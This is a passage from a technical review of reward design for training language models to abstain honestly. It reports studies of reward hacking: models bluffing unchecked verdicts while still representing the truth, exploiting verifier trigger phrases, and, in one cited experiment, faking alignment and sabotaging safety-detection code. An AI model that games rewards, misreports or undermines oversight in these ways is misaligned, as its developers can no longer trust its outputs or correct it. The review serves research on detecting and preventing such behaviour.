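| Support only | 41% / 51% | 0.33 / 0.16 | 11.7 / 8.6 | 11% / 2% |
| Checklist only | 10% / 15% | 0.55 / 0.53 | 36.0 / 34.5 | 38% / 6% |
| Support, checklist and preference | 27% / 38% | 0.50 / 0.46 | 24.9 / 17.8 | 29% / 6% |

The combined reward was the only one in the study that improved both models on every measure of quality here. But most of Qwen's gain in support came on tests that supplied a document. When it wrote biographies from memory, the share of fully supported answers fell from about 10% to 0%. *From Refuse to Richness* attributes the low scores on that test to the models' limited knowledge, but that doesn't explain why Qwen got worse.

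*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) controls the number of claims more directly. Each claim earns 1 if it is right and 0 if not, minus a fixed penalty ε, so ε acts as an abstention threshold: a claim adds to the expected reward only if its probability of being right is above ε. A model could still raise its reward by adding easy, irrelevant claims, so the whole answer gets −1 if its relevance score is too low.

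### Checking facts inside the reasoning

A reasoning model can reach a right answer through false statements. In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that rewarding only the final answer may reinforce such reasoning. Their reward gives +2 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and adds or subtracts 1 point for formatting. If the answer is wrong, the model can earn back 1/15 of a point for each fact in its reasoning that Wikipedia supports, up to 1 point.

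This reward doesn't address the problem they describe, because it ignores the reasoning whenever the final answer is right and counts supported facts without subtracting unsupported ones. The measured effect is also small. For a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on worked examples, adding the fact reward to the other two raised accuracy from 4.04% to 4.56% on SimpleQA and from 13.80% to 13.90% on a Chinese version.

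SimpleQA accuracy here counts only the questions that the model attempts. Amatya and colleagues ran the released model on 500 SimpleQA questions and confirmed that this accuracy had risen, from 2.0% before training to 5.7% after. But the model declined 93.0% of the questions, up from 10.2%, and gave two right answers, down from nine.

They say the reward also gives +1 for a refusal, though the June 2025 version of *KnowRL* doesn't list this. With that reward, refusing scores higher on average whenever the model's chance of being right is below two-thirds, or below one-half if its reasoning earns the full point for facts. A model this weak should then refuse almost everything. In their training runs, it did so without the warm-up or at the released learning rate, but it refused only 0.2% of the time with the warm-up and a lower rate, so the rewards alone evidently didn't determine what it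 learned.

*FARCA* (2026) avoids two of these weaknesses by averaging the scores of the facts, weighted by reliability, and applying the result to both right and wrong answers. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) checks each sentence of the reasoning against evidence. When Wang and colleagues verified every claim in the reasoning, results improved on questions with a supplied document but worsened on open questions. They suggest that the judge counted tentative ideas as false claims, even though the model later corrected them. They instead had the model summarise its reasoning and checked the summary.

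### References that exist

A student project at Stanford University shows that a reward can be easy to verify and still miss part of what the reader needs. In *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Goyal trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to cite real papers when answering medical questions. A program looks up each reference in two scholarly databases. To calculate the reward, it subtracts twice the number of references not found from the number found, divides the result by the total number of references, and makes a small deduction for sentences that have no citation. An answer with no references gets −1.

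The share of fabricated references fell from 85.5% to 76.7%, measured on four answers to each of 40 test questions. The number of references per answer hardly changed, so the model gave 71% more real ones. Goyal gave answers without references a score of −1 to discourage them, but that score is too high. The average answer scored −1.56 before training and −1.31 after, so the model would have scored higher by leaving out all references. It rarely produced an answer without references, which is probably why it didn't learn to leave them out.

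The program checks that a cited paper exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it. On one specialised question, the trained model began citing famous papers on other subjects, which earn the same reward as relevant papers. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training models that includes rewards for research tasks, describes a stricter check that compares each claim with the sources cited in the same paragraph and separately judges whether the claim is relevant to the question. This check requires a judging model, so it is less certain than a database lookup.

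## Paying for a claim the verifier cannot check

A model reviewing a Python function can call it buggy and give an input on which it fails. A program can confirm the claim by running the function on that input. But no test can confirm that a function is correct, because tests can only reveal failures. A reward for answering "correct" can at most require that the function pass the available tests. If the function has a bug that those tests miss, calling it correct is a bluff, a false claim that earns the reward every time.

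The same asymmetry affects ordinary training on code. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured it on three sets of programming problems. Every solution that the public tests rejected was wrong, but so were 20% to 67% of the solutions they accepted. The paper's remedy is to train only on rejected outputs, which makes them less likely without directly reinforcing accepted ones. This wouldn't stop a code reviewer from bluffing, because its verifier can reject only failed counterexamples. Making those less likely leaves more probability for both bluffs and working counterexamples.

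In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out which payoffs lead a model to bluff and tested their predictions on logic and code.

### When a bluff pays more than an attempt

Suppose that a function is buggy and that "correct" earns b without any check. "Buggy" earns r if the counterexample works, which happens with probability p, and 0 otherwise. In a GRPO group of n rollouts, k bluff and the rest attempt a counterexample. The expected mean reward is (kb + (n−k)pr)/n, and subtracting it from the two expected payoffs gives

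expected advantage of a bluff = (n−k)/n × (b − pr)

expected advantage of an attempt = k/n × (pr − b)

Whatever the mix, training favours the bluff when b is greater than pr. The boundary is at pr/b = 1. This is Chow's rule with the roles reversed, since the certain payoff now goes to the bluff instead of to "I don't know". (The same comparison roughly predicted where the model stopped answering in Bottman and Oblomkov's runs with an abstention reward.)

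Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.7 and earns r = 1 when it does, while a bluff always earns b = 0.8. An attempt then earns 0.7 on average, so pr/b is 0.875 and training favors bluffing. In a group of four bluffs and four attempts, each bluff has an expected advantage of +0.05 and each attempt −0.05. If three of the four counterexamples work, the mean reward is 0.775, and the advantages are +0.025 for each bluff, +0.225 for each working counterexample and −0.775 for the failed one. Training makes the three working counterexamples more likely, but the advantages of the four attempts add up to −0.1, so the verdict "buggy" becomes less likely. The designer could reverse this by lowering b below 0.7 or raising r above about 1.14.

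These figures use advantages that aren't divided by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO and in Bottman and Oblomkov's runs. In this example, dividing reverses the result by changing the average total of the four bluffs' advantages from +0.20 to −0.18. The change comes mainly from groups in which all four counterexamples work. The rewards are then 1 and 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so dividing turns advantages of +0.1 and −0.1 into +1 and −1. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that dividing would move the boundary for one of their models from about pr = b to r = b, but they didn't train with division.

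Other work supports comparing payoffs this way. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) proved that, in a simplified model with two rewards of equal size, GRPO converges on the one that the policy can earn more reliably, even if the policy starts out favouring the other. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a maze-solving policy could learn to use a safe fallback selectively if the reward for the fallback was lower than the policy's success rate. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the direction of the initial push on cheating outputs correctly predicted in 33 of 39 runs whether training would suppress cheating.

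### Testing the boundary

Bottman and Oblomkov ran most of their experiments on Datalog, a simple logic language. Each problem lists some facts and rules, such as "p3 follows from p1 and p2", and asks whether a goal follows from them. The model can support "derivable" with a proof and "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow, and a program can check either. To imitate the code problem, they gave a reward of 1 for a valid proof and 0.6 for answering "derivable" without one, which is a bluff when the goal doesn't follow.

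For code, they used short Python exercises. Half the programs were reference solutions, and the other half were copies with one change that made them fail a hidden test. In one exercise, on the terms of an arithmetic progression, the altered copy multiplies by n − 2 instead of n − 1. On the input (1, 5, 2), the reference returns 9 and the copy returns 7. Answering "correct" earned 0.3 on every program, and no tests were run, so each buggy program stands in for one whose bug the tests miss. Real tests would catch many of these bugs, so bluffing would earn less. Xu and colleagues found that public tests caught 82% to 91% of wrong solutions.

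The Datalog runs used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on proofs two or three levels deep. The code runs used Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. All three models had supervised training before reinforcement learning, which used eight rollouts per question. Bottman and Oblomkov measured p for each model beforehand, then varied r. They counted a run as surviving if, at the last evaluation, the model still gave the honest verdict on at least 60% of underivable problems or buggy programs, and as collapsed if it did so on 20% or less. The "sharpened" models had extra training with a reward given only for valid proofs and lists.

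| Model | p before training | Highest pr/b below which runs collapsed | Lowest pr/b at which every run survived | Seeds at each end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, depth 2 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 2, 4 |
| Datalog, depth 2, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1, 1 |
| Datalog, depth 3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 1, 2 |
| Datalog, depth 3, sharpened | 0.77 | none collapsed | 1.07 | –, 3 |
| Qwen coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 1, 1 |
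| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 1, 1 |

No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. Sharpening also changed the outcome at a fixed payoff. With r/b at 1.39, all three seeds of the depth-3 model collapsed, but none of the three seeds of its sharpened version did. Sharpening had raised p, which increased pr/b from 0.92 to 1.07.

The evidence is weaker than the number of rows suggests. Many of the bracket ends are based on one seed, and the code brackets are wide because runs at 1.25 had neither collapsed nor recovered when training stopped. The work is a preprint whose code and data aren't yet public. None of its models has more than 3.8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the boundary holds for much larger ones.

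### How a run below the boundary can recover

The comparison treats p as fixed, but rewarding only valid evidence also trains the model to produce better evidence. If p rises far enough while the model still makes attempts, attempting will have a higher expected reward than bluffing. If the model stops making attempts before then, training has no successful attempts to reinforce.

Bottman and Oblomkov isolated this effect with a control that rewards the honest verdict at random. The verdict receives r with probability equal to the model's starting p, whether or not the evidence is valid. The average reward is the same at the start, but better evidence does not increase it.

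In four runs with the verifier on depth-2 Datalog at pr/b = 0.95, the share of honest verdicts fell to 6–48%, then recovered to 68–85% after 160 steps. In all four runs with random rewards, the share ended at 1% or less. With the verifier, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, which raised pr/b to about 1.06. Nearly all of the rise came from better evidence, not from attempting easier problems.

Runs recover only within a narrow range. At 0.93, one of two depth-2 runs survived, and at 0.80 every run collapsed. On depth-3 problems at 0.92, three runs with the verifier ended with 20% to 47% honest verdicts, compared with at most 0.2% for runs with random rewards. The verifier runs' success rates had passed the boundary by step 40, but their honest verdicts had by then fallen to between 4% and 15%, so recovery was slow. Across nine matched pairs below the boundary, five runs with the verifier survived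 and none with random rewards did.

Bottman and Oblomkov also built a simulation of this process and fitted it without using the runs it was meant to predict. It gave each of the three depth-3 runs a 4% to 13% chance of surviving, and none survived. This is a weak test because failure was likely, but the simulation also correctly predicted that these runs would stay above the random-payment runs. Near the boundary, the simulation gives only probabilities, and two runs that looked alike for the first 30 steps ended differently.

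### Why honest verdicts fall at first

Runs just above the boundary first move towards bluffing, although they should become more honest from the start. This happens because the unchecked claim is true in the other half of the training set. On a correct program, "correct" earns b and "buggy" earns nothing, so training rightly makes "correct" more likely. The same parameters produce the verdict on every program, so "correct" also becomes more likely on buggy ones.

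The size of the effect is easy to estimate for code. On a buggy program, an attempt gets pr − b more reward than a bluff on average. On a correct program, answering "correct" gets b more than answering "buggy". Suppose the model is equally undecided about both kinds of program, and an update on one program moves the verdict on all the others equally. Then "buggy" becomes more likely only if pr − b > b, or pr > 2b.

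Bottman and Oblomkov derive the general condition, to a first approximation, as

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, with κ = s × W_o c / (W_t b)

Here p̃ is the success rate, weighted towards questions on which the model still gives both verdicts. W_t measures how undecided the model is on questions where the unchecked claim is false, and W_o measures the same for questions where it is true. Where the claim is true, the right verdict earns c more than the wrong one. The factor s measures how strongly updates on one group of questions carry over to the other. Measured from the models' gradients, s is 0.89 for the Qwen coder and 0.99 for Phi, which puts the starting requirement at about pr/b = 2.1 for both.

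This extra requirement fades during training. Once the model labels nearly all correct programs as correct, the verdicts within each of their groups agree, and those groups stop producing updates. κ then falls towards zero and the boundary returns to 1.

At pr/b = 1.25, the Qwen coder called 66% of buggy programs buggy before training, none at step 40 and 39% at step 100. Phi's rate fell from 65% to 7%, then recovered to 49% by step 200. A developer who stopped either run early would have concluded that the payoffs had failed completely. The dip was milder on depth-2 Datalog, where honest verdicts at pr/b = 1.07 and 1.25 fell from 99% to between 84% and 94% before recovering to at least 94%.

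The dip disappeared when training left out the correct programs. In the one run that tested this, again with the Qwen coder at 1.25, the model called 92% of buggy programs buggy at step 10, compared with 26% when training included correct programs. But by step 30 it called every program buggy, including the correct ones.

### Paying too much for "buggy"

Carry-over also works in the other direction, from buggy programs to correct ones. If the reward for answering "buggy" on buggy programs is large enough, training on them makes that answer more likely on correct programs too, and this outweighs the updates from the correct programs themselves. From their measurements, Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that this would begin at a pr/b of about 2.2 for both code models. They trained each model once below that value and once above it. The table gives the percentage of buggy programs called buggy,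 followed by the percentage of correct programs called correct.

| pr/b | Qwen coder | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66 / 80 | 65 / 74 |
| 0.95 | 0 / 100 | 3 / 100 |
| 1.25 | 39 / 97 | 49 / 94 |
| 2.00 | 74 / 79 | 66 / 78 |
| 3.00 | 93 / 45 | 87 / 52 |

(All trained models had 100 steps except Phi at 1.25, which had 200.)

At a ratio of 3, both models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Earlier in training they did worse, with the Qwen coder recognising only 13% of correct programs and Phi 30%. A designer who measured only bugs found would still choose a ratio of 3. With correct and buggy programs weighted equally, the Qwen coder's accuracy was 69% at that ratio, compared with 73% before training, and even the best payoff, a ratio of 2, raised it only to about 77%.

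A designer can't simply raise r to avoid the early dip, because the ratio at which honest verdicts rise from the start is almost the same as the ratio at which the model begins to reject correct programs. The problem was much smaller on Datalog, where a valid proof earned 1, more than a bluff, so training on derivable problems pushed the model more strongly towards the right answer for them.

Larger models also learn to edit programs that have no bugs. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair buggy programs, with a reward based only on whether the result passed its tests. Before and after training, they asked the models to fix 1,512 programs that had no bugs. A 4-billion-parameter model left 30.6% of them unchanged before training and 19.3% after. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 31.1% to 26.9%. Adding a reward for making only the necessary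 edits raised the shares after training to 48.0% and 45.8%, even though the training set still contained no correct programs.

In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), Deng, Li and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to judge competition programs. The easy claim was that a program was faulty, since 85% of them failed the official tests. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the model mostly stopped testing the programs. Its tool calls fell from 4.9 per rollout to fewer than one, and its accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

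They therefore cut the reward for a correct "unaccepted" verdict without evidence to 0.05, and added 0.75 for an input that makes the program fail and small rewards for intermediate steps. A correct "Accepted" verdict still earned the full reward of 1 without evidence, because no input can prove a program correct. After training with these rewards, the model found a failing input for 62.7% of faulty programs, up from 40.6%.

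Deng and colleagues also tried an extra penalty of 0.5 for accepting a faulty program. On harder problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but the share of correct programs that the model accepted fell from 76.7% to 62.9%. They trained the final model without the penalty.

### Starting generous and then cutting the payoff

If a model can survive lower payoffs once p has risen, a developer can begin with a high r and reduce it later. Bottman and Oblomkov propose two steps:

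1. Train with the verifier at a payoff that puts pr/b above 1.
2. When the model's current success rate would keep pr/b above 1 at the lower payoff, cut r to that level.

They trained the depth-2 Datalog model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, which raised p from 0.77 to 0.87. They then cut the reward to a level that would have put the original model at 0.95. Honest verdicts stayed between 89% and 99% for another 100 steps. When they replaced the verifier with random rewards in the first 100 steps, p didn't rise, and honest verdicts fell to 29% after the cut before recovering to 83%. They ran each schedule only once.

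For depth-3 problems, sharpening served as the generous phase. It raised p from 0.66 to 0.77, and the model then trained for 160 steps at the payoff that had put the original model at 0.92. In all three runs, the share of honest verdicts stayed at or above 67% and ended between 78% and 82%, while training at that payoff from the start ended between 20% and 47%. The three runs began from the same sharpened model, which had already received 200 more steps of reinforcement learning than the comparison model.

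Nobody has reported testing this schedule on code, where the generous phase would be riskier. A ratio of 3 made both code models reject correct programs. Sharpening wouldn't work on code, because a model rewarded only for valid evidence would never be rewarded for answering "correct".

### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that calls every goal derivable may have lost the ability to tell which ones are. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov took the depth-2 Datalog model before reinforcement learning and fitted a probe to its activations at the end of the prompt. The probe classified 99% of new problems correctly. They then applied it, unchanged, to ten collapsed models trained from that model.

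In the collapsed models, the probe still ranked a derivable problem above an underivable one 92% to 99% of the time. On depth-3 problems, where the probe was less accurate to begin with, it did so about 90% to 95% of the time. The models almost always gave the false verdict on underivable problems, but they had kept the information needed to answer correctly, so losing that information can't explain the collapse.

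The probe's scores had also shifted, so with its original cutoff it classified 55% to 98% of underivable problems as derivable, matching the models' false verdicts. If the probe's reading is taken as the model's belief, then training changed the belief along with the answer. The ranking shows that the distinction survives, but not that the model uses it to produce its verdict. Testing that would require changing the relevant activations to see whether the answer changes, as Kumaran did for stated confidence.

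Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the collapse is bluffing. The models give false verdicts while still representing the truth, which supports this conclusion but doesn't show that they intend to deceive. A reward that favours one verdict can produce this behaviour even if the model has no aim concerning the reader's beliefs. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't probe the code models, so a false "correct" there could come from a model that detects the bug or from one that missed it, and the verifier rewards both equally.

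## Verifier errors and exploited rewards

Bluffing earns reward because the designer rewards a claim that nothing checks. Verifiers also misjudge outputs they do check, and a model may learn to exploit these errors. Four kinds of error matter for abstention training.

| Fault | Example | What training then encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a wrong output | "I don't know, but probably 1912" counts as an abstention, though the date is false | Adding the phrase to guesses |
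| Rejects a right output | "The question leaves out the dog's weight" counts as an error because it isn't the set phrase | Answering defective questions |
| Credits the form of honesty without the substance | "I don't know" earns the abstention reward on a problem the model could solve with more work | Giving up early |
| Ignores how the model reached its output | The model declines a defective question because it is short, without noticing what is missing | Relying on a cue that fails elsewhere |

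A model can avoid the penalty for errors by hedging its guesses. If the verifier looks for the reference answer first and the refusal phrase second, "I don't know, but probably 1912" earns 1 when the date is right and 0 when it is wrong, as if the model had abstained. The model then maximizes its reward by guessing every time.

The last two faults can occur even if the verifier follows its rules perfectly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out that what counts as an error depends on what the designer wants. If the designer wants valid reasoning, rewarding a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false acceptance.

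### Random errors

Suppose the verifier makes its mistakes at random. It accepts a right answer with probability TPR (the true-positive rate) and a wrong one with probability FPR (the false-positive rate). With a reward of 1 for acceptance, a right answer earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference, J = TPR − FPR, is known as Youden's index. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that in a large GRPO group

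average advantage of a right answer − average advantage of a wrong answer = J/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Right answers become more likely when J is positive and less likely when it is negative. Learning therefore reverses only if the verifier accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

If a model gets a question right 25% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, half of the accepted answers are wrong. The mean reward is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.50, so a right answer has an average advantage of +0.90 and a wrong one −0.30. With a perfect verifier, the advantages would be +1.73 and −0.58, so the model still learns in the right direction, but at about half the speed. If the verifier instead accepted 50% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the advantages would be −0.15 and +0.05, and training would make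 the model worse.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipping verdicts at random. They used eight rollouts per problem, no KL penalty and five runs per setting. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
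| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change occurs at J = 0, as the theory predicts. Rad and colleagues also argue that noise with a positive J slows learning without changing the final accuracy, but their runs stopped after two passes through the data, before the noisy runs had caught up. Their equations show that final accuracy does depend on J when there is a KL penalty. Models also differ in ways that J doesn't capture. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% when none were, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% were flipped.

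A developer who knows a verifier's error rates can adjust the training updates to account for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* derives a correction that needs only the rate of false rejections. The method estimates this rate during training by sending some rejected answers to a second verifier. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers, but they also report that the correction failed when errors in the reference answers were correlated with the model's mistakes.

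### What random errors do to the abstention threshold

The result about J compares right answers with wrong ones. It doesn't cover the choice between answering and abstaining, which errors can upset even when J is well above zero. Under the standard ternary reward, answering is worthwhile when the chance that the verifier *accepts* the answer is above t*. That chance is FPR + qJ, so the model should answer when

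q > (t* − FPR) / J

The table applies this to some measured error rates, assuming that the verifier recognises every abstention. The judging model's rates are those reported earlier for 500 mathematics problems. The science figure is the top of Gupta and Joshi's range for rule-based checkers on general science questions, and the calculation assumes that these checkers accept no wrong answers.

| Verifier | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Actual threshold if t* = 0.50 | If t* = 0.75 | If t* = 0.90 |
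|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Rules, mathematics | 86% | 0% | 0.58 | 0.87 | never answer |
| Rules, science | 58% | 0% | 0.86 | never answer | never answer |
| Judging model, mathematics | 84% | 34% | 0.33 | 0.82 | never answer |

A penalty of 9 for errors should train a model to answer only when it is at least 90% sure. With any of these real verifiers, the same penalty would reward the model for refusing every question.

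Experiments with an accurate reference check give some support for calculating the threshold this way. Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with the ternary reward. Before training, the model got 70% of its answers right, so it should stop answering once the penalty exceeds about 2.3. It kept answering in one run with a penalty of about 3, and had largely stopped in two runs with a penalty of about 9.

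The error rates also depend on settings that few papers report. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics verifiers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same correctly rewritten answers. Changing the configuration halfway through a project could therefore move the abstention threshold as much as changing the penalty would.

### Errors a model can learn to trigger

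Real verifiers make systematic mistakes. They reject particular formats or accept particular phrases, and a model can learn which. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such mistakes in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They had a perfect verifier for these sums and could add faults to it.

When the verifier rejected right answers in one common format, the model stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as with the perfect verifier. False acceptances did more damage. One faulty verifier accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any containing "python". Gupta and Joshi quote final accuracies of 64.3% for the first and 0.6% for the second, compared with 85.6% for clean training. With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start and then did mostly correct arithmetic. It stopped improving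 because almost every rollout already earned the full reward. With "python", it wrote code it could not run and gave an arbitrary number as the result.

The error rate before training didn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse from a fault that the model rarely triggered at first. The outcome depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much more reward it received when it did. The model didn't exploit a fault that fired only half the time.

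A refusal phrase can become a trigger of the same kind. If the verifier rewards "I don't know" without checking whether the question has an answer, the phrase is guaranteed a reward on every question, as it was in the early *Abstain-R1* runs. Requiring a fixed phrase also gives the model a very short trigger to learn.

Judging models have such triggers even when no one has added them. Gupta and Joshi describe one run in which 94% of outputs shrank to a stock opening phrase that the judge accepted. In another experiment, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Empty outputs are a particular danger when a reward penalizes only false claims, because an empty output contains none.

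### Can a model game a rule?

Some researchers have claimed that rule-based rewards can't be gamed. Gupta and Joshi cite PRIME, a method whose developers call exact matching unhackable. They also cite an earlier survey, which claims that RLVR effectively eliminates reward hacking because a policy can't trick a compiler or a proof checker.

Rule-based checkers for mathematics accept almost no wrong answers. When Huang and colleagues trained against a fine-tuned judging model, the training reward diverged from true accuracy near step 450. This didn't happen when they used rules. Even rules that accept some wrong answers sometimes do little harm. In one experiment in the survey, incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on separate problems hardly changed, and the share of false acceptances didn't grow over 800 steps.

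The first counterexample came from *Tulu 3*. Mroueh notes that with a weak KL penalty, the Tulu 3 model began to exploit the reward for meeting checkable constraints. A program that counts words doesn't measure whether they are useful to the reader, so a model can satisfy the constraint while its response gets worse.

Later experiments found the same problem in reasoning tasks. Helff and colleagues asked models to find a general rule that explains a set of labelled examples. The verifier was deterministic and made no mistakes about the labels, but it checked only whether the output gave each example the right label. Models trained with RLVR often listed the labels without stating a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of hard tasks. Gupta and Joshi discuss this work, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) also covers it.

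The claim therefore holds fairly well when the rule checks what the designer wants, such as a matching final number when only the number matters. It fails when the rule checks a proxy. Abstention training always includes a proxy, because a program can confirm that the model wrote "I don't know" but not that it didn't know.

A stronger KL penalty can slow the exploitation, and may be enough if training is short. But it limits good changes to the model as well as bad ones, and Rad and colleagues conclude that it can't make a misleading verifier useful.

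### Phantom advantages

Developers often add small rewards for length or format to the main reward. GRPO can make these small amounts very large. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, used the reward

r = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − 0.3 × min(length/512, 1)

with length in characters. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, four with 100 characters and four with 400. Their rewards are −0.06 and −0.23. The standard deviation is 0.09, so after division the short answers have an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, exactly as if four had been right and four wrong. Yu calls these *phantom advantages*, because they come from a group with no information about correctness. Here they teach the model to fail in fewer words.

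DAPO's filter should discard such groups, but the widely used training library verl lets developers choose which quantity the filter compares. If they choose the total reward, the filter treats an all-wrong group as varied and keeps it. Yu compared the options on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which started at about 71.5% accuracy. The table gives accuracy after 40 steps.

| Groups discarded | GRPO (mean of four runs) | Dr. GRPO (one run) |
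|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 71.8% |
| Those with equal total rewards | 4.0% | 74.7% |
| Those all right or all wrong | 75.4% | 73.8% |

In the failed runs, answers shrank to between 3 and 18 tokens. In DAPO's own training code, changing this one setting lowered the final accuracy from 76.3% to 16.0%, with no error or warning. Dr. GRPO avoids the collapse because it leaves the advantages small, at about ±0.09 in the example above.

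Most of Yu's other results come from single runs of 40 steps with one family of models. The danger also depends on the shortcut, since neither a reward for longer wrong answers nor one for correct formatting caused a collapse. Phantom advantages matter only when a model fails often. A 7-billion-parameter model that already solved 91% of GSM8K produced at most one all-wrong group in a batch of 32.

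Abstention training needs its own filter, which should compare outcomes (right, abstained or wrong) before the code adds any bonus. A filter that counts right answers discards the groups from which a model learns to decline, and one that compares total rewards keeps groups whose answers differ only in length. Comparing outcomes fits Yu's advice to define explicitly which groups carry no information.

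### What exploiting a reward does to other behaviour

A model that learns to exploit a reward may also become less honest in situations unrelated to that reward. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested this at the AI company Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to exploit rewards, then trained it on exploitable coding environments from the company's production training. The model learned to exploit them, and it also began to pretend to share its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious users, and sabotage safety research. When asked to help write code for detecting reward exploitation, it tried to weaken that code 12% of the time.

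Ordinary safety training on chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Telling the model during training that exploiting the reward was acceptable worked better. It still exploited the reward, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The wider effect seems to depend on how the model interprets the exploitation, as well as on the reward. The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in normal training, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of exploits and chose environments vulnerable to them.

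Exploitation can also pass from one model to another. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which six models first imitated another model's outputs, only 1.2% of which contained exploits. Two of the six began exploiting the reward within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Exploitation may be hard to detect from a model's internal activations. Bottman and Oblomkov cite work in which probes for deception in general were much worse at recognising exploitative code than a probe built for that kind of task.

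### Confessions

If a model has exploited a reward, it could at least be trained to report the fact. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*:

1. The model answers a request as usual, and the answer receives its usual reward.
2. A further prompt asks for a confession, a report on whether the answer complied with the instructions and where it fell short.
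3. A judging model scores the confession for honesty alone.
4. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so admitting a fault costs the model nothing.

A version of GPT-5 Thinking was trained and then tested in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour, including hallucination and reward exploitation. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

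The 4.4% figure depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it broke its instructions in 20% of cases, a 4.4% rate would mean that it concealed or missed about one fault in five. The researchers describe the improvement from training as modest, so the model already had much of this honesty before training.

Confessions also can't report a false answer that the model believes, which limits their use against ordinary factual errors. They should work better for guesses, since a model that guessed a birthday could say so afterwards without losing the reward if the guess was right. But the user would still see the guess, and training would still encourage it. The judge that scores the confessions is also a verifier, so it can make errors, and a model might learn to confess in whatever way scores highest.

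### Checks to run before training

Training logs can't replace outside checks. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing a case in which every accepted answer is right with one in which some are wrong. If the verifier gives the same rewards in both, training produces the same logs, so no monitor that reads only the logs can distinguish the cases. Suppose acceptance rises from 60% to 80%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 40%. The logs would show the reward rising by 20 points, but it would take independent information about correctness to detect that answers that are both accepted and right had fallen from 54% to 48% of the total.

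The evidence above suggests five checks:

1. Have people label a few hundred of the starting model's outputs as right, wrong or abstaining, and compare their labels with the verifier's. Put the two error rates into the threshold formula to see when the model will find it worthwhile to answer. Repeat this with later checkpoints, because error rates change. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of wrong answers that a verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them got stronger.
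2. Run the verifier on outputs that deserve no credit, such as an empty answer, a refusal of an easy question, a refusal followed by a guess, and a list of several possible answers.
3. Calculate what the model would earn by giving the same response to every question, and compare that with what it earns now. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend measuring the success rate on the model that will be trained and leaving a margin.
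4. Count the groups in which every answer is wrong before adding any reward for length or format, and confirm which quantity the filter compares.
5. Set aside labelled questions that never contribute to the reward. During training, stop and read the outputs if the reward rises while accuracy on these questions doesn't.

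## Testing whether the trained model abstains well

A developer can't tell from one number whether a trained model declines the right questions. For example, suppose two invented models each receive the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. Model B gets 40 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on the other 50. The table compares them with a program that refuses everything.

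| Measure | Model A | Model B | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right, of all questions) | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| Error rate (wrong, of all questions) | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Accuracy when answering | 50% | 80% | undefined |
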